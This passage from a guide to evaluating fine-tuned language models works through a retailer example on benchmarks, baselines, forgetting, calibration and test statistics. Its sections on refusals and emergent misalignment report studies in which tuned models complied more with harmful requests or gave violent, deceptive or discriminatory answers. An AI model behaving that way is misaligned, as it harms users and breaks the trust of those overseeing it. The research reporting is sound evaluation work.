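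The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests demand details that the task never specified, so good solutions fail, while others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the later score came from broken tasks. Even if all the tests were sound, passing them would not guarantee acceptance. The evaluation group METR found that project maintainers reject some code that passes.

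### Hidden test data and official guidance

Keeping the questions secret is one way to address contamination. NIST (2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which it launched in July. Organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It then publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

AITE began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from only one model. NIST will accept few outside tests in AITE's early phases, so the retailer is unlikely to get its support messages included soon. Keeping a test secret also doesn't fix its faults or make its task relevant. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

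NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March. Researchers at Princeton University responded that accuracy is not enough and asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective. A best-practice document from an international evaluation network, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results, which is where buyers most need help.

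### The case for benchmarks

Despite these faults, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Among models scored on the same benchmarks, two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a test on 27 models that used five known scores for each model and otherwise only data from before its release, the median error was 4.83 points.

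A team making a shortlist can therefore compare models on a few benchmarks and ignore the rest. The predicted scores put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, after the researchers allowed a five-point margin. But models on a shortlist are often less than five points apart. The published scores also come from different test set-ups, and changing the software that runs a benchmark can move a score by more than five points.

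The same correlations mean that a supplier's table of forty scores is much weaker evidence than forty independent tests. Kearns examined the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. In a standard statistical model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that such general factors largely reflect model size.

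Kearns's alternative includes size in the model directly:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here B′ is the table of scores after a transformation that allows for guessing and for S-shaped improvement. The number of weights in each language model is n, and w describes how each capability grows with size. L describes how much each task depends on each capability, and E is the remaining error, including quirks of individual tasks. In this statistical model, the shared variation is spread more evenly, with three main factors accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

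The evidence for this approach is mixed. A version with the same transformation but without size gave almost the same three shares, so the transformation probably explains the more even spread. When Kearns predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis, the average error was 1.156, against 1.473 for a rival method, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.637). All 19 tasks were multiple choice. Kearns shows how to quantify construct validity, but a buyer cannot yet use the method to certify that a benchmark measures what it is named for.

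### Rankings on unfamiliar tasks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict one published score from others, but a buyer needs to know how a model performs on unpublished tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition in which 149 teams entered AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again on hidden tasks. A rank correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

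For planning, the correlation was 0.69 among 20 teams, so the public ranking was a fair guide to the hidden one. Average scores still fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. For execution, the correlation was −0.13, but the comparison included only 13 teams, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The two rankings could be unrelated or moderately related, but they are unlikely to match closely. Patel and colleagues call this result only suggestive. They cite an earlier analysis of six agent benchmarks, in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

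Patel and colleagues conclude that leaderboards should rank systems partly by how well their results hold up on new tasks. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and they have not yet tested the scoring formula they propose. The evidence so far is compatible with the strong correlations that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found, because benchmarks can separate strong models from weak ones across a wide range and still put close competitors in the wrong order.

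### What a buyer may infer from a score

Suppose three of the retailer's twelve general models trail the rest by thirty points on several benchmarks that resemble its work. The retailer can reasonably rule those three out for prompting. It should be slower to drop a small model that it plans to fine-tune, because fine-tuning can make such a model outperform much larger ones, as it did at T-Tech.

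If the remaining models score within about five points of one another, and the scores come from different suppliers, the retailer should treat the models as tied. It can then choose two or three on price, speed and data protection and run those on its own test set. Before the retailer relies on any benchmark, someone who knows the work should read about twenty of its questions with their scoring rules, because such a person can often spot faults like the unmentioned function name.

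A model's score on a public benchmark is less informative than how that score compares with other models' scores. A model that gets 80% will not necessarily write acceptable drafts 80% of the time, because the retailer's messages may be easier or harder than the benchmark's tasks and its staff may apply different standards. The score also does not apply to a version of the model that the retailer has fine-tuned.

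## Comparing a tuned model with its alternatives and finding what tuning damaged

On delivery questions, 92% of the drafts from the retailer's fine-tuned model were acceptable, compared with 84% for the large prompted model. The retailer might therefore use the tuned model only for those questions, but it should first find out how much of the difference came from fine-tuning and what else the training changed.

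### A ladder of baselines

A baseline is the alternative that a candidate must beat. One baseline is rarely enough, because a new system usually combines several changes to the old one, such as a different base model, better instructions, new reference documents and fine-tuned weights. A team can separate the effects of these changes by testing a series of versions, each of which adds one change to the version before.

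| Version | Acceptable delivery drafts |
|---|---:|
| Small model, plain prompt | 60% |
| Small model, optimised prompt with worked examples | 74% |
| The same, with the delivery policy retrieved for each message | 81% |
| Fine-tuned small model, with its own optimised prompt and the same policy | 92% |
| Large general model, with its own optimised prompt and the same policy | 84% |

The tuned model scores 32 points higher than the plain prompt, but 21 of those points were available without any training, so the retailer can attribute at most 11 to fine-tuning. The choice between the tuned model and the large one depends on the eight-point difference between them.

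The ladder should also include the current system, in which staff write replies from scratch. Graders can score old staff replies on the same scale, but the retailer needs to compare staff who have drafts with staff who don't, which requires a live trial.

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) treats a prompted and a fine-tuned version as two implementations of one specification, to be measured with the same tests. Many comparisons are less fair because the team spends far more time on the training data than on the prompt. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) found that the effects of prompting and fine-tuning partly overlapped on chemistry tasks, and each added less when the other was already good. A fine-tuned model's large gain over a weak prompt may therefore shrink once someone improves the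 prompt.

Comparing models with plain prompts can also rank them in the wrong order. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below two other models on chess puzzles before automatic prompt optimisation and above both afterwards.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical way to optimise a prompt. A program runs the prompt on training examples and collects the failures. A language model then proposes revisions, and the program keeps the one that does best on separate validation examples. After at most three rounds, the best prompt is run once on a test set that was not used in the search. This test is necessary because the search overfits. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples but 5.2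 on test examples. Three of them improved on the validation examples but got slightly worse on the test examples.

Each model needs its own prompt search. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), which tested prompts for correcting grammar, Qwen3-8B scored 50.74 with the starting prompt and 52.28 with one optimised for it, but only 23.64 with one optimised for Gemini. In tests on code for designing computer chips, *VeriInteresting* (2026) found that the best prompts for an original model often hurt its fine-tuned version's performance, so reusing the original model's prompt could make fine-tuning look worse than it is.

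### Why one training run is not enough

The 92% came from a single training run. Training is partly random, and a number called the random seed determines the random choices, such as the starting values of any newly added weights and the order of the training examples. A different seed produces a different model from the same data.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent several weeks trying to raise its accuracy with better data and different training schedules. They then trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured from single runs.

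The usual error bar does not include this variation. With 1,000 test questions, the choice of questions accounts for about 3.4 points either way, but that figure treats the model as fixed. To detect a true difference Δ between two training methods, a team needs roughly

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method, and one of 3.2 points takes about 40.

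Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the resources for neither. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Other work suggests that their result was not a fluke. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

Suppose two more runs at the retailer score 90% and 85%. The three-run average of 89% is the better estimate of what its data and method produce. But the retailer will release only one set of weights, so it needs to test those weights before deciding whether to release them. It should choose among the runs on its development set, because picking the best of three final test scores would favour a lucky run.

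### Abilities that the model loses

Even if the tuned model beats every baseline on delivery questions, it may have become worse at something else. A regression test checks whether a change has damaged something that worked before. To find damage from tuning, the retailer should compare the tuned model with the same small model before tuning, since the large model had different strengths to begin with.

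The most general damage is forgetting. Training changes weights that also support other abilities, and if the new examples never exercise those abilities, nothing in the training corrects the harm. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their parents. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or coding, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate nutrition from English descriptions of meals. General scores fell by 33.2 points on average.

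After tuning, the nutrition models answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. The share of non-food messages they recognised as such fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. When the meal description was in another language, the share of replies in that language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. These two drops account for much of the average loss, but the mean loss over the other nine measures is still large, at 23.7 points.

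Tuning doesn't always cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested clinical models on general German benchmarks and found no catastrophic forgetting and, in several cases, a small improvement. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) argues that nobody can predict how much a model will forget from the training method alone, so a team has to run a general benchmark before and after tuning.

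A drop on such a benchmark may reflect only how the model formats its answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw common-sense scores fall by 3.0 points across all 12 of their tuned models. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The models had become worse at ending with the answer line the prompt requested. This is a real failure for software that reads that line, but more common-sense training data would not fix it.

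A stable average can also hide damage, because gains on some examples can offset losses on others (*HyperRepair*, 2026). The retailer should keep the result for every message and read the messages whose result changed from acceptable to unacceptable. It also needs regression tests for its own tasks, such as answering French customers in French, because a general knowledge benchmark would probably miss a failure there.

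For severe forgetting, Tang and colleagues offer a repair that needs no further training. The tuned model answers first, and its parent then writes the final reply with that answer as context. This brought general scores back to within 2.2 points of the parent's on average and kept most of the specialised gain. It requires a second model call for every message.

### False answers after training on new facts

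Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can make it wrong about facts it knew before, as Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and looked for the cause.

Researchers asked Qwen 2.5-1.5B many factual questions under varied prompts. They classed the facts it always answered correctly as known and those it never answered correctly as unknown, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts left out of training. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts only, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

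Interference between similar items likely causes the forgetting. Teaching the model that an invented city with a realistic name is in Greece damaged its answers about real cities. Using random codes instead of realistic names caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the model had run out of capacity to store facts, the codes should have done as much damage as the names.

The effect was smaller on ordinary training data. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 below its level before training. Penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself reduced the drop in accuracy in the main experiment from about 15 points to 2.

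The retailer's old replies contain many facts the small model could not have learned in its original training, such as courier deadlines and product names. The retailer can remove these facts from the training replies and supply them as documents at run time. To test for damage from tuning, it should list questions that the original model answers correctly every time and ask the tuned model the same questions.

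### Confidence scores that no longer work

Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer and send low-scoring answers to a person. The scores are calibrated if, for instance, about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1%.

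The order of the confidence scores matters more than their exact values for deciding which drafts to check. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well 12 kinds of score separated good answers from bad, using six models on translation, question answering and mathematics. After fine-tuning, 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task got worse and 104 got better, but the change was statistically significant in just 43 of those that got worse and 47 of those that got better. The original model's behaviour did not predict whether a score would get better or worse.

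One cause is that confidence also depends on how similar an answer is to the training data. A tuned model can give a high score to a wrong delivery date because the sentence around it resembles hundreds of staff replies it was trained on. If the retailer has been sending drafts with confidence below 0.6 to a supervisor, it has to set that threshold again using graded drafts from the tuned model.

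### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's trained refusal of harmful requests even when the new data is harmless, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2024. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

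Fine-tuning on general instruction data usually weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did not. Exceptions included one model whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after tuning on school mathematics problems. Runs that differed only in their seed were a median of five points apart, and up to 26. The retailer therefore cannot assume that its data is safe because it is polite, or rely on a test of one run when releasing another.

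A model that refuses less after tuning may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones internally, or it may still separate them but refuse less often. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to each original model and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. The probe separated the two kinds of request at the end of the user's request about as well as before in all 138 tuned versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. *DataShield* (2026) also found that tuned models still distinguish harmful requests but comply with them more readily.

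A probe shows which information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Still, these results suggest that a repair should target the step from recognising harm to refusing. For the release decision, the retailer only needs the refusal rate, which it can measure by sending the same harmful requests to the model before and after tuning. It can include harmless requests that sound similar to check for over-refusal.

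### Misbehaviour far from the training task

Fine-tuning can damage a model's answers to harmless questions as well as weaken its refusals of harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, sometimes gave violent or anti-human answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

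Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misaligned, but it doesn't do so in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They also trained each model on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure examples from the general degradation caused by fine-tuning. Two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned on both seeds, and three others on only one.

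They also pointed out that Betley and colleagues' best-known result comes from eight questions chosen because they drew interesting answers. On those questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In most cases, the misalignment appeared after the model had learned nearly all of the coding task. Stopping training earlier kept 93% of the task performance on average, with no statistically significant misalignment, though a small effect could have gone undetected. Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Some think training strengthens a "misaligned persona" latent in the model, while others stress the intent that the examples imply or the training process itself.

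A single misalignment rate can also hide what changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model used up. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5. Among pairs of tuned models with the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models tuned on insecure code scored zero on those questions on average, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

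The two newest models changed least, with Qwen3.8-27B changing by only 0.001 on average. The training method reached less of that model's unusual architecture, which may explain the small change. Domingues and colleagues used one seed per combination, so the exact ranking of models is uncertain.

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), judge models marked 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned after models were trained on unusual but harmless preferences. Rates that low are hard to interpret without a control, because a judge model may flag a few per cent of any model's answers.

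The retailer can ask both the original and the tuned model a few hundred open-ended questions unrelated to shopping, and score several behaviours separately. It should ask some of these questions inside the full production prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when the questions resembled the training prompts, so a test that never includes the production prompt could miss such misbehaviour.

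### Prompts that differ from those in training

A fine-tuned model learns its task together with the surrounding text in its training examples, so it may fail at the task if the production software lays out that text differently. The differences can be in the system instructions, the order of the fields or the chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply).

*Augur* (2026) describes a tool for rehearsing how people will react to product changes, in which a tuned Qwen3-32B had to choose one of five verdicts. With the tool's own prompt, it was right in 8 of 11 cases. With a generic prompt, the same model got none right, because it proposed actions outside the five options. Of the three models compared, it was the best with the tool's prompt and the worst with the generic one. Eleven cases are very few, and the score of zero reflects a failure of format more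 than of judgement, but any software that needed one of the five verdicts would still have failed in every case.

Gains from tuning can persist when the prompt is reworded. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used a single prompt template to train 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. Each tuned model did better with its worst rewording than its original did with its best. The skill may have transferred more easily because the required answer was always just a number.

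The retailer should save the exact text that reaches the model in production, including markers, and compare it with a training example character by character. Then it can run the tests with that text and with the variations its software produces, such as an empty order field or a long email thread. Finding one good wording is not enough, because Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the best wording differs from example to example. This interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variation on average.

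### Edited prompts need regression tests too

A prompt edit should be tested even though it leaves the weights unchanged. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested four additions of the kind people make to improve a prompt: a short reminder to follow instructions, a list of generic rules, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance written so as not to conflict with the task. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check.

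| Task and model | Original | Reminder | Generic rules | Full prompt | Careful guidance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data extraction, Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Data extraction, Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answers from documents, Llama 3 8B | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Answers from documents, Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Following instructions, Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
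| Following instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but lowered its score for document-based answers from 26 to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have released the change. The same rules slightly raised Llama's score for document-based answers, so the effect of an edit also depends on the model.

The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to put down to chance, but differences of three or four cases could be chance. The huge extraction gains came largely from a weakness in the original prompt, which let the models wrap their data in extra text that broke the required format. Commey wrote the tasks, prompts and checks alone, generated some of the cases from templates, and ran each case once. The document check looks for citation marks and expected words, so an answer can pass even if its source doesn't support it.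 Thirty cases are enough to reveal a collapse like Qwen's, but would usually be too few to detect a loss of five points.

### The retailer applies its rule

Before the final tests, the retailer writes down a rule for deciding whether to use the tuned model on delivery questions. The tuned model must beat the large model's 84% by at least five points. It may score no more than three points below the untuned small model on replying in the customer's language, and no more than one point below it on withholding other customers' details. These figures are again invented.

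| Test | Before tuning | After tuning | Rule | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Acceptable delivery drafts | 81% | 92% | At least 89% | Passes |
| Reply in the customer's language | 98% | 96% | At least 95% | Passes |
| Withhold other customers' details | 99% | 91% | At least 98% | Fails |

The retailer does not release the model. If it had averaged the three changes (+11, −2 and −8), it would have found a small improvement and might have released it. Even if staff read every draft, the retailer has no evidence of how often they would catch the leaks. Each test needs enough messages to tell a real loss from chance, especially where the limit is one point.

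The retailer could train again with examples of correct refusals, or stop the training earlier. Either would produce new weights, so the retailer would have to repeat all three tests, partly on fresh cases. It would be safer to change the software so that the model receives only the records of the customer who is writing. The model then cannot disclose another customer's order from those records, however it was tuned. It could still repeat details from the old replies in its training data, so the retailer should remove names and addresses from those replies before the next training run.

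## How many test cases, and how sure the result is

The retailer's release rule requires a gain of at least five points on delivery drafts and allows a loss of at most one point on withholding customers' details. A small test can miss differences this small or show them by chance.

### The error bar on a pass rate

Suppose the retailer trains a new version and tests it on 400 customer messages drawn at random from its traffic. The baseline writes 312 acceptable drafts (78%) and the tuned model writes 328 (82%). Another 400 messages would have given slightly different results, because some batches happen to contain more hard messages. This variation is sampling error, and the standard error measures its typical size. For a pass rate p on n independent cases,

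SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 2.1 points for the baseline. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, here from 73.9% to 82.1%. If the retailer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true pass rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these methods for language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger unseen population, so the error bar describes how precisely the score estimates performance on that population.

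This error bar leaves out other sources of error, such as prompt wording and consistent grading mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### Comparing two models case by case

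If the retailer had tested the two models on separate sets of 400 messages, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.8 points. But both models answered the same messages, and a hard message tends to lower both scores. Comparing the scores message by message removes much of this shared variation.

| | Tuned draft acceptable | Tuned draft unacceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Baseline draft acceptable** | 284 | 28 |
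| **Baseline draft unacceptable** | 44 | 44 |

The retailer scores each message +1 if only the tuned model succeeded, −1 if only the baseline did, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 16/400, the same four-point gain. The variance of these scores is

σ_D² = (44 + 28)/400 − 0.04² = 0.178,

and the paired standard error is √(0.178/400), or 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 8.1 points.

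The interval just includes zero, so the retailer cannot rule out that tuning made no difference. The retailer also cannot conclude that the models are equal, since a gain of eight points fits the data about as well as no gain. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 72 messages on which the models disagreed. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 44 to 28 would occur about 8% of the time.

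How often two systems disagree can matter more than the size of the gain. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the two systems compared for the smaller gain disagreed much less often.

### How many cases would settle it

The number of cases needed to detect a true gain δ is

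n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / δ)².

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With the variance above, n is about 875 for a four-point gain and about 3,500 for a two-point gain. A 90% chance of detecting the four-point gain would take about 1,170 cases. With 400 cases, the retailer had a 47% chance of detecting a true four-point gain, so its inconclusive result is unsurprising.

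The retailer should set δ to the smallest gain that would change its decision, not to the observed gain, which is itself uncertain. A guardrail can need more cases than the main measure. Suppose a retrained model is truly no worse than its parent at withholding customers' details, and the two disagree on 2% of messages. The retailer then needs about 1,570 cases for an 80% chance that the interval rules out a loss of one point or more.

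*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this calculation to 40 comparisons between models on four public benchmarks. The benchmarks could reliably detect every gap above five points but none of two points or less. Pairing cut the required number of cases by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala wrongly attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is paired. Kotawala also warns against the common shortcut of multiplying an unpaired calculator's result by one minus the correlation between the models. With three of the five tools examined, this gave 515 cases in an example that needed 1,028.

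Running each case several times can also narrow the interval. Miller's formula separates the two kinds of variance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is how much the true difference between the models varies from case to case, σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's average variance between runs on the same case, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. More runs shrink the last two terms but leave ω² unchanged.

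Miller gave no data on how large these terms usually are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated them for many pairs of models and found that scores usually varied more between runs than between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models had to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one with averaged runs. If half the variance in the retailer's example came from chance in the drafts, averaging five runs per message would reduce the standard error from 2.1 to 1.6 points. Wang studied only tests with right or wrong answers, so the retailer should check how much scores for its own drafts vary between runs.

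### Cases that come in groups

All these formulas assume independent cases. If 400 messages come from 100 customers, a model that misunderstands one customer's order may fail on all four of that customer's messages. The design effect measures the cost:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. In a paired comparison, ρ refers to the differences between the models. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the 400 messages are worth about 210 independent ones. The paired standard error rises from 2.1 to 2.9 points.

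Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this correlation from the test results themselves. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs many groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied mathematics problems made by changing the details in a set of templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to clustering the errors, raised this only to 85%. Estimating ρ from separate earlier data and widening the intervals accordingly brought it close to 95%.

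The retailer therefore gains more from new customers than from extra messages by the same ones. It also has to decide what counts as a group. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, as groups. For one pair of models 6.6 points apart, this raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, because the gap came mainly from a few subjects. Grouping by subject is appropriate if another version of the test might cover different subjects. Qiu found that ordinary intervals on a mathematics test were wide enough when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels stayed fixed. The retailer knows what share of its traffic concerns deliveries, so it can fix that share in its test and treat customers as the groups.

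### Small test sets

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages are roughly normally distributed when there are enough cases. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that even with 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time.

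The Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, gives 84% to 100% for the same 20 successes. A simple Bayesian method that treats every pass rate as equally likely before seeing the results gives almost the same range. For small paired or clustered tests, only Bayesian methods came close to the intended coverage in the main simulations. Those simulations favoured the Bayesian methods by drawing pass rates from the distribution that those methods assumed. With other distributions, the Bayesian methods still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. For a single pass rate, the retailer can use the Wilson interval at any sample size.

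### Choosing the best of many

During training, a team often saves many versions of a model (checkpoints) and keeps the one with the best score, which is partly luck. Suppose 16 checkpoints are equally good and any two disagree as much as the models in the 400-message example. Each score then has about 1.5 points of random error of its own (2.1/√2). The largest of 16 independent normal errors averages 1.77 standard deviations, so the winner's score will be about 2.6 points too high on average. Real checkpoints from one run are usually more alike, which reduces the bias.

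*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that picking the best of several prompts has the same effect. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better on the same set of test cases. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate cases when the set had 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh cases removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points, so the retailer also needs enough fresh cases.

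Public leaderboards have the same bias. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the systems again, and measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling this excess to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 new records in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. The tasks could not reliably separate the 13 systems in the leading group. The correction doesn't address the faulty tests and contamination that OpenAI found in the same benchmark.

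Testing many differences also produces false alarms. Among 40 comparisons of equally good models, a 5% threshold produces two false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of test cases each one needs. The retailer's guardrails differ because a model has to pass all of them. Adding guardrails makes a good model more likely to fail one by chance, but it doesn't make it easier for a bad model to pass.

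### Looking at the results early

Checking results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm in a similar way. If two models are equally good and the retailer tests for a difference after every 80 cases, stopping at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm by case 400 is about 14% instead of 5%. Adding 475 messages to the inconclusive 400 and testing again would also raise the risk. The simplest solution is to set the number of cases in advance and test once, on 875 fresh messages.

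A team that needs to stop early can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as valid at every stopping point. These intervals are wider, however, and in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a comparable method needed 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test.

Testing can also stop once the interval is narrow enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian version of this rule, which requires that the cases come in random order and the model not change during the test. Inspect, the evaluation software it discusses, does not shuffle cases by default. If the retailer's file began with all the easy delivery questions, the test could stop before it reached any cases about dangerous products.

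### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all the similar questions that the set represents. If customers ask only the 30 questions for which a retailer has legally required answers, the retailer needs to know benchmark accuracy. For new customer messages, it needs to know generalized accuracy, and that estimate is more uncertain because the test cases are only a sample of the possible messages. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

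Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. A standard version for right-or-wrong answers is

Y_ijr ~ Bernoulli(p_ij)

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = α + β_i + u_j, with u_j ~ N(0, σ_u²).

- Y_ijr is 1 if language model i answers question j correctly on run r, and 0 otherwise.
- p_ij is the probability of a correct answer, and "Bernoulli" means that each run is like a toss of a coin weighted by p_ij.
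- log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) is the log-odds, a scale on which effects can be added without taking a probability below 0 or above 1.
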